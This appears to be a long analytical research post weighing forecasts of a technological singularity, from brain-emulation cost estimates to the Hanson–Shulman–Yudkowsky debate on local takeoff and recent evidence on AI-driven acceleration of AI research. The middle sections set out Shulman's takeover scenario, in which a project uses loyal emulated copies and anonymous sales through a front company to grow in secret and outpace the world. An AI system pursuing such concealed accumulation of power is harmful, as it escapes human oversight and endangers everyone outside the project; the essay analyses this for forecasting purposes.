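AI already does much of the tedious work of mapping brains. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons remembers thinking at the time that brain emulation was absurd.

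Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize what real ones look like. It can reject implausible joins between fragments without human help, and Schons credits it with cutting the checking by a factor of about 80. Two other methods could help. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue up to twentyfold in a gel, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. The research organization E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart.

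Schons gives two prices for a first mouse connectome with these tools: $100 million over about five years, and the low hundreds of millions. The higher price is easier to justify. If checking became 80 times cheaper across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's figure for it would fall to between about $90 million and $260 million. Adding Wellcome's figure for imaging gives a total of roughly $290 million to $560 million. Reaching $100 million would require much cheaper imaging too.

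Either price would be a huge drop in three years, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. The US National Institutes of Health hopes to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028. Hanson's range for human emulation begins that same year, so the early end of his range is now out of reach.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome. The 2026 memo more optimistically estimates that the microscopes would cost about $4 billion if engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the best methods of preparing tissue. Nobody has done that yet, and imaging the brain would still take 16,000 microscopes a full year.

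AI speeds up analysis much more than it speeds up chemistry. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, for example, and preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks. The memo estimates that if AI could do all the intellectual work tomorrow, experiments on neurons would still take 3 to 12 months, a trial on a mouse 2 to 4 months and the human scan 2 to 4 months, for a total of 7 to 20 months. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that very capable AI could shorten the wait from decades to a year or two. Forecasts that extend the present pace of neuroscience, including those below, leave out this possibility.

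### What probability do the forecasts support?

Most recent forecasters give a date without a probability. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these numbers optimistic, says they depend on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, and says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The human estimate is also for a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not the copy of a particular person that Hanson's scenario requires.

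The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if" and "likely a few decades away". The 2026 memo puts it in the mid-2040s at the earliest. All three forecasts come largely from one group's reading of the evidence, since an Allen Institute scientist contributed to the 2025 report and the memo relies mainly on that report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a single large funder could change the schedule.

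That leaves Sandberg's distribution as the only one with numbers, and it assumes that somebody can turn scans into working models. His main version gives a 40 percent chance of emulation by 2064 and 60 percent by 2080, once we count the fifth of runs in which hardware never becomes good enough. The exponential version gives only 25 percent by 2101. If his assumption has a 70 percent chance of holding, the figures fall to 28, 42 and about 18 percent.

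If research continues at its present pace, emulation seems to have between a one-in-six and a one-in-two chance of arriving this century, and only a few percent chance of arriving before 2040. These odds are high enough to count as McAllister's "some significant probability", but too low to predict that emulation will arrive.

The 70 percent figure is invented, and new evidence could change it more than any other number here. Some of that evidence may soon come from zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish tracing the wiring, they can test how well structure predicts activity in a single animal over seconds to hours.

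Learning is a harder problem, and the most important thing to measure is how synapses change over hours and days in a working brain. Most existing models keep their connections fixed. According to the memo, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory, so it would be useless as an engineer. The rules governing how synapses change also seem to be easily disrupted. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation by slightly altering the brain's chemistry, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and talk. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore start out as the right person but become less like them over time.

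No current method can make this measurement directly. Microscopes that resolve every synapse work only on dead tissue, so they capture each brain at a single moment. The alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and destroy them at different times to see what has changed, though cells in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

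## Would an explosion through emulation start in one place?

The first emulation will run in one building, just as the first replicator formed in one pool. That alone matters little, because a rival might have an emulation running a month later. The origin of life is a useful precedent only if the first project outgrows the rest of the world before others catch up, which would be a local takeoff. Hanson and Shulman both took emulation seriously as a route to machine intelligence, but they disagreed about whether it could lead to a local takeoff.

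### A lead of about a year

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, describes many projects racing for an enormous prize. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most early projects would fail, and rivals would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

Hanson found it hard to see how the leader in brain emulation could be much more than a year ahead. The losers would have to retool before they could copy the winner if there were many very different ways to emulate a brain, but he couldn't imagine that many. He also expected news of a success to attract huge investment, even if the first emulation was very expensive.

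The leader could also lose its place later. It would have to make emulations cheaper than the workers in some profession, mostly through many small improvements. Winning over regulators and customers might then take months or years. Different projects might be the first to build a working emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make them really cheap. Hanson thought the winner might earn trillions of dollars more than its rivals, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he saw no way for one project to take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

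The one-year figure is a guess, and it depends on which technology arrives last. If everyone is waiting for cheaper computers, several projects will probably be ready at about the same time. If the last requirement is a discovery about how synapses change, the group that makes it could be alone for longer.

In "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post in the same debate, the economist James Miller gave a reason to expect plenty of warning. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computers and use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. That might be enough to prove that an emulation worked, years before emulations were cheap enough to change the economy. Rivals would have time to catch up, but Miller also expected governments to respond by spending trillions on secretive crash programmes.

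### Why chimpanzees could not catch up

Hanson thought some innovators gain huge leads and others don't mainly because innovations differ in how easily they leak to rivals. The form of life that now covers the Earth left no trace of any competitor, and humans left all other animals far behind. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbours.

The brains of human ancestors improved through changes in their genes, and genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees could not copy the improvement, so it could spread only as humans spread. Farmers did displace some of their neighbours, but people could also learn farming by watching and talking to farmers, and they could learn industry in the same way.

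This explanation has the advantage of also applying to the origin of life. It also makes a local start depend on the barriers between projects, which people can examine in advance. But it rests on about four cases, and two of them are so old that nobody can check what the competitors were like.

Emulation software could leak more easily than farming methods, since a thief who copied the files would have the whole design without needing to understand it. It could also leak much less if its owner kept it on a server. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out in June 2008 that such a program is extremely difficult to reverse-engineer, while farming and industrial methods are hard to hide because rivals can see how they work. Another reader, commenting on the blog's post "Emulations Go Foom", argued that information technology gives unusually large advantages to whoever is first. Hanson asked for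 reasons to think this was especially true of emulations.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Likewise, one project's improvements might soon run on another's emulations, but biological brains could not use them. Hanson's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that no single project would outgrow the others, but much less reason to expect that people without emulations would keep up with those who had them.

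### A workforce of copies

Hanson had made an exception for powerful cartels, and Shulman replied that emulation would make cartels easy to build. A project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology and then copy them. It would have millions of workers who all started with the same aims, and it wouldn't have to compete for the few thousand experts in the world. It could test the copies' loyalty far more thoroughly than any employer can, even with tests that destroyed some of them, and it could regularly restore them from saved versions to keep their aims from drifting.

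Hanson doubted that copies would be so loyal. He argued that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Yudkowsky, who mostly sided with Shulman, mentioned that many clever emulations who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. Copies of one engineer would presumably also share that engineer's blind spots.

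Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. This only partly answers Hanson, because such selection requires many groups of copies that are already competing. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that loyal groups would eventually succeed than to the claim that the first team would be loyal.

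The team would also need computers, and *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* suggests several ways to get them. A government could hand over a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at ordinary human speed. A private firm could have its emulations produce music, games and books. It could sell these works through an existing company without revealing who made them, and spend the income on more computing. The firm would not have to move the emulations anywhere they might be stolen. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and prove its success by immediately producing a long original text on any subject they named.

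Shulman thought such a project could keep its secrets for at least a few months, as companies and armies often do. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept secrets better from Germany than from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathized with communism. A staff of loyal copies would not have that problem. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets were impossible to keep. This is true, but Shulman needed only a barrier that would last until the leader's advantage was overwhelming, even if it was weaker than the one between species.

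He also thought it absurd to expect a government to let a private firm carry on, because emulations would push wages below what a human needs to live and upset the military balance. He thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to knowingly allow this. Hanson answered that governments leave most electronics largely unregulated, and that emulation would displace competitors by costing less, as most new technologies do. Shulman's argument is stronger here. By Hanson's own account, emulation would replace human labour in almost every job within a few years, and no government has ever had to deal with a cost-saving technology that did that.

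But seizure by the state would not make a local takeoff certain. Several governments would probably run programmes, as Miller expected the United States and China to do. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and did not use that lead to take over the world. But Miller reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, so some influential people did want to use it.

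Hanson's deeper complaint was that Shulman and Miller assumed everyone would behave as if they were already in a total war. Shulman denied that war was inevitable. He wanted treaties with inspections because he thought states able to disarm all their rivals safely would tend to do so.

### What does an emulated engineer cost its owner?

Shulman, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the leading project could do research more cheaply than its rivals. Shulman argued that a project with cheap emulated engineers could use them to design even cheaper ones. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling a product at a profit makes a firm rich, but other rich firms can pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research, and Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

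The opportunity cost of using something is the value of the best alternative use the owner gives up. Suppose the leader can run an emulated engineer for $20,000 a year and rent it to other firms for $150,000. If the leader keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up the $150,000 in rent. A rival pays the same amount to rent one. The low running cost makes the leader richer, but a year of an engineer's research costs both firms the same.

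Hanson added that if buying from yourself at cost were a great advantage, firms would form huge cooperatives to get it. He said that in practice conglomerates tend to be inefficient. Miller supported him on a related point, that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

The argument depends on the leader renting out its emulations. Shulman thought the leader would do better to keep them, because selling the technology would mean losing sole control of it. Rivals would then have to hire human engineers. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, a billion dollars buys a rival 5,000 years of research and buys the leader 50,000. Borrowing doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the rival still can't rent emulations.

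Even a leader that rents out some of its emulated engineers has an advantage while it is the only seller. Suppose it can rent out 10,000 at $150,000 each, but would have to lower the price to $100,000 to rent out 20,000. Its income would rise from $1.5 billion to $2 billion, so the second 10,000 would bring in only $50,000 each. The leader therefore gives up $50,000 for each of those engineers it keeps for research, while a rival pays $150,000 for each one it rents.

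Hanson showed that a low running cost gives no advantage in research when anyone can rent emulations at the market price, while Shulman showed that being the only one with the design gives a large advantage while it lasts. Hanson's own account of the market makes Shulman's case quite likely at first, because he expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulations, and until then the leader would have few outside customers to give up. But he also thought the leader would be unable to resist the income from selling, and if he was right, the advantage would shrink once sales began.

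### How much is a year worth?

Whether a one-year lead is decisive depends on how much the leader grows in that year. In the simplest case, a rival follows the same path as the leader but starts later. The table gives the leader's size relative to the rival's.

| Doubling time | Leader is one month ahead | Leader is one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (the present era in Hanson's 2008 article) | 0.4% larger | 5% larger |
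| 18 months (Hanson's 2001 model) | 4% larger | 59% larger |
| One month | twice as large | about 4,100 times as large |
| One week | about 20 times as large | about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as large |

The last figure is far beyond what physical limits would allow, but the table still shows a tension in Hanson's position. He forecast an economy that doubles every week to month, yet he took comfort from a lead of only a year. British industrialists could be decades ahead without conquering everyone else partly because their economy grew much more slowly.

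Hanson reasonably replies that these rates describe a whole economy. To double in size every month, a project would need chips, power stations and buildings, and it would have to buy most of them from others, who would grow along with it. This doesn't apply to growth from better software alone, because a project could make its emulations cheaper to run without building factories. Shulman's feedback loop of emulated researchers matters most here. If the loop accelerated, the leader's advantage would keep widening instead of staying at a fixed ratio.

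Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a deliberately extreme example. If a trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would happen to find it within the same five seconds. High enough returns on self-improvement therefore produce a single winner almost regardless of how many projects there are or how much information they leak. In a slower process, rivals have time to use leaked information.

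### The odds, and what they apply to

In "Setting the Stage", Hanson put the odds of a single hand-coded system suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. These estimates don't cover emulation, and neither man gave a separate one for it. Hanson thought a takeover by one AI would be less of a worry if emulations already existed, because the AI would have less of a hardware advantage over them.

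The two figures differ at least tenfold, although both men listed direct coding as a likely route. Shulman and Hanson likewise disagreed about emulation despite starting from the same description of it. Shulman quoted Hanson's description at length, but argued for a local takeoff where Hanson expected a competitive market. So the lesson about a single starting place could hold for emulation, which McAllister gave as an example of a foreseen route. McAllister was right that the origin of life gives no evidence about where a foreseen singularity would start, but Shulman argued from copying, secrecy and the cost of research instead.

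### Later views

In December 2008 Hanson wrote that the "real sticking point" with Yudkowsky was locality. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. To do that, a lone project would need a long run of powerful insights into architecture. Even 20 insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

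He still held this view in 2013, when he repeated that recent jumps in growth had spread their gains more and more equally. He wrote that these jumps seemed to come mainly from better ways to share innovations, and called this a useful but weak guide. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that innovation mostly consists of many little things, so human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

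Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, described three things as quite rare: very uneven technical advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the first two probably go together, since an ability to improve oneself would itself cause fast progress. That would make all three more likely to coincide. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in a thousand. If the second always brought about the first, the chance would be one in a hundred.

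In 2013 Yudkowsky moved slightly towards Hanson's view. He accepted that the richest country doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders, and that human ancestors outgrew chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees. He still expected a local takeoff, mostly because he expected very high returns on self-improvement. But sharing through open-source chess programs had sped up progress, and this, together with Hanson's argument, had shifted him towards thinking that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He added that the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy, such as how much money and talent one project received.

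### How large are the leads now?

Nobody has built an emulation, so the closest evidence comes from companies that develop AI by other methods. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts US models about seven months ahead of China's and says the US has about ten times as much computing power. This fits Hanson's guess that a leader would not be much more than a year ahead. It is weaker evidence for leakage, because ten times the computing power might give a lead of only seven months even if nothing leaked.

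One company can pull ahead of another even when both work in the same country and hire from the same pool of people. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in the areas that mattered. Its lead was especially strong in coding agents, which write software with little supervision and speed up AI research. This is a mild version of the process Shulman described, in which a project uses its own product to build the next one, though Anthropic's lead did not put OpenAI out of the race.

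Secrets have leaked too. TheZvi's *AI #162* reports that in a single week of 2026, the public learned through a badly configured website system that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Mythos, and also got the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rivals learned that a better model existed, which is the kind of news Hanson expected to attract investment, but neither leak gave them the model, so they still had to build their own. Anthropic gave Mythos to people who defend computer systems before offering it to everyone, so a developer can hold back its best model for a while even after the public learns that it exists.

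These leads all arose while people still directed most AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes a July 2025 workshop whose report warned that automating AI research and development could lead to "strategic surprise". At the present pace, rivals have a fair chance of closing a seven-month lead. If the leader's abilities doubled every month, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable as its rivals.

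## Has machine learning become the known route?

The companies racing to automate AI research all train large neural networks, which fit neither of the two approaches Hanson listed as feasible in 2008. Such a network is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as writing code, and the computers adjust the numbers to reinforce whatever led to success.

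Programmers design the procedure for training a neural network, but they don't write the skills the network acquires. Training, like emulation, doesn't require them to work out what intelligence is, and it needs no brain or scanner. Trained networks are also very cheap to copy, which is the feature of emulations that mattered most to Hanson's economics.

### Who was closer in 2008?

Hanson expected emulation to succeed before direct coding, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. Yudkowsky was right that emulation would not come first. One leading laboratory already uses trained networks in most of its research, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. He was less right about the method, because he expected success to come from deep insights into how minds work.

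Hanson had put more weight on content than on insights into architecture. In "I Heart CYC", a December 2008 post in the debate with Yudkowsky, he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Trained networks partly support both men's views. The learning procedure is general and fairly simple, but it achieves little without an enormous amount of content, which it absorbs from text people have already written.

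Hanson still favoured emulation in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of emulations. He had asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. This estimate, extrapolated from past progress, now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky's admitted mistakes were in the same direction. In 2017, after the program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go better than any human, he wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of such gains, and that events had turned out more extreme than the position he had argued against Hanson. Hanson replied that a simple program's success at one game is poor evidence about how complicated a general intelligence has to be. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best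 model, was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to become.

### How automated research could feed on itself

The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, summarizes the loop this way: there is a number that falls as models improve, clever ideas make it fall, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three steps. More capable AI increases research labour, in both the number and quality of AI researchers. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. More effort produces more capable AI. Weakness in any one step can stop the loop from accelerating.

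Most of these models depend on r, the same returns parameter that determined the outcome in Shulman's model of emulated researchers. In his model, progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1. In 2025 the research organization Forethought used a central guess of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58 percent chance of being above 1.

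Forethought combined this range with guesses about the initial jump in speed after full automation and how much further software could improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gave about a 60 percent chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all AI research, and they leave out growth in hardware. The researchers chose the inputs largely by judgement, so the results are best read as a summary of what they believed.

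### What if experiments need more computers?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many researchers cannot run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. The CES formula that Hanson used for his growth eras can express this:

E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here E is research effort, L is labour and C is computing power, all measured relative to their present levels, while ρ sets how easily labour can replace computing. If C stays at 1, L grows without limit and ρ is below zero, the labour term shrinks to nothing and E approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −1, unlimited labour can only double research effort. The limit is 4 with ρ at −0.5 and 32 with ρ at −0.2. Modestly different estimates of ρ can therefore imply either a mild speed-up from automation or something close to an explosion.

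Past data are a poor guide to ρ because AI companies have usually expanded their staff and their computing power together. They also make r hard to estimate, because some new algorithms help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Part of the apparent gain from research may therefore come from larger computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵.

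Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion on fixed hardware but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. His argument depends on a guess about how companies keep their records, so he asks them to publish the data.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

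In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported measurements of the number in Barak's summary, the loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model.

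Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

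Loss misses much of AI progress, so progress as a whole did not become seven times faster. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

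| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was less capable than o1 or o3. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss barely changed. Pretraining began to contribute again in 2026.

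The shape of the curve might also come from a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that change cannot by itself explain a bend in 2026. Microsoft has since measured one of its own models on the same text with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the low figures less likely to reflect a peculiarity in how OpenAI trains on its own code.

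### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The loop would produce a steeper curve, but so would several ordinary causes. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reconstructs how this could have happened without a loop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used, and it could take advantage of this in a few larger runs over the following months. On this account the bend is a backlog clearing, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the delayed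 ideas and the spare hardware.

The timing favours this explanation for the start of the bend. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so if a model came out in early 2026, its developers must have settled its design in 2025. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 were among the best models available for much of the second half of that year, and a later test found that they were of little use for inventing better training methods.

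The evaluator METR ran this test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed took people around 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for a gain of about 4 percent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. The newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, and the contest's maintainer found many of the ideas unoriginal.

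The test is a fair measure of how well AI can invent improvements to a heavily optimized program. It is less informative about how much AI can speed up research by writing and running experiments that people have designed. Models have also improved since the test was done.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the loop more strongly. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three models better than any the company had released. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the findings ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop). Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

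METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them could explain why it had lasted. It credited about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the contributions add up, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast.

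The 80 percent figure deserves less confidence than the twofold speed-up because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the evidence that METR found most convincing. Other figures from the company are consistent with a loop that people still mostly direct. Claude, Anthropic's AI, has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

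Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had usually assumed. Large gains therefore do not always need much larger training runs, which gives some support to the expectation of a software explosion. But this doesn't show whether people or AI systems thought of the algorithms, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

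Progress has also accelerated before without a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. The acceleration came with new training methods and more computing for each answer, so acceleration alone is not enough to identify its cause.

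### Would the speed-up continue?

Even if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, the acceleration so far would fit both an approaching explosion and a single large step up in pace. If r were well below 1, progress would still speed up for a while, because research effort rises as AI takes over more of the work. It would slow down later, as each further improvement became harder to find.

It reveals somewhat more about the computing bottleneck. Suppose AI alone made research effort 1.8 times as large while computing power stayed the same. If ρ were −1, so that unlimited labour could at most double the effort, this would have taken nine times as much labour. If ρ were −0.2, it would have taken about 3.5 times as much. Measuring how much AI had added to Anthropic's research labour would begin to distinguish these cases, but the published evidence is too thin to do that.

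Davidson concludes that AI supplies much more research labour than he had thought, and that each unit of effort achieves a bit more. He changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can make up for limited computing. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps, but not against a ceiling at several times the present pace. He now thinks an explosion is more likely, but still "far from inevitable". That seems right, since he is least sure about the step that would matter most after full automation.

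In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that full automation is so close. Many forecasts extrapolate from METR's measure of the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Naam compares these forecasts with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

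One of these forecasts was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Naam finds that real AI is falling further behind this scenario, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report on Anthropic as showing that the speed-up in research is several months ahead of it. Both could be right, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic and METR's report covers only Anthropic. The two comparisons also measure different things. AI that can rarely finish a long project alone may still double a laboratory's pace if it does most of the short tasks and people put the results together.

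### How good were the forecasts?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but he still greatly underestimated scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. He predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. The superforecasters underestimated revenue by less, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion in July. Forecasters may therefore be worse at predicting AI's test scores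 than its revenue growth.

Specialists in automated research also underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Before METR's own team looked at Anthropic, it did not expect to find a substantial acceleration there. In February 2026, a simple forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's research notes, projected 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. Nine months later, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put full automation less than a year away.

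Longer forecasts have not yet been tested this way. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that it happens this century.

The same kinds of people underestimated the pace of progress elsewhere, but that alone does not justify making these dates earlier. Todd scored short-range predictions, many about things that AI companies work hard to improve, whereas the 2050 question includes every occupation that resists automation. However, the panel answered in April and May, before METR reported on Anthropic and before OpenAI published its losses. A feedback loop in AI research would also shorten the wait for all the remaining occupations at once, so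 if the panel left it out or thought it weak, its dates could be wrong by decades.

### Kind, date and speed

In broad terms, people clearly foresaw the kind of process now under way. In 1965 Good described machines that design better machines. But the specific routes on Hanson's 2008 list were hand-coding and emulation. Large networks that learn from text fit neither, so a singularity through them would have come by an unlisted route. By 2025 Forethought was giving numerical ranges for automated machine-learning research, which is a known route for anyone forecasting since then. It is also a better candidate than emulation for the process McAllister had in mind. It already works in part, although nobody has shown that it will cause a singularity.

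Forecasters did much worse at predicting the date. In 2008 Hanson wrote that progress so far did not strongly suggest machine intelligence within the next few decades, and Yudkowsky did not dispute this. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 or 2028, even Kwa's model from early 2026 will have put the date four or five years too late. Such errors matter a great deal to anyone preparing for the event, but a process that arrives earlier than expected is still the one forecasters described.

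The claim to foresight is weakest on speed. A range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both slowing and explosive research progress, so the 2025 models showed what the speed would depend on but didn't predict it. No published forecast in this debate gave the month when OpenAI's loss would start to fall faster, or the size of the change.

The consequences are even harder to predict. Thezvi reports that when OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely agrees. He thinks AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take around three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. Pachocki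 writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.
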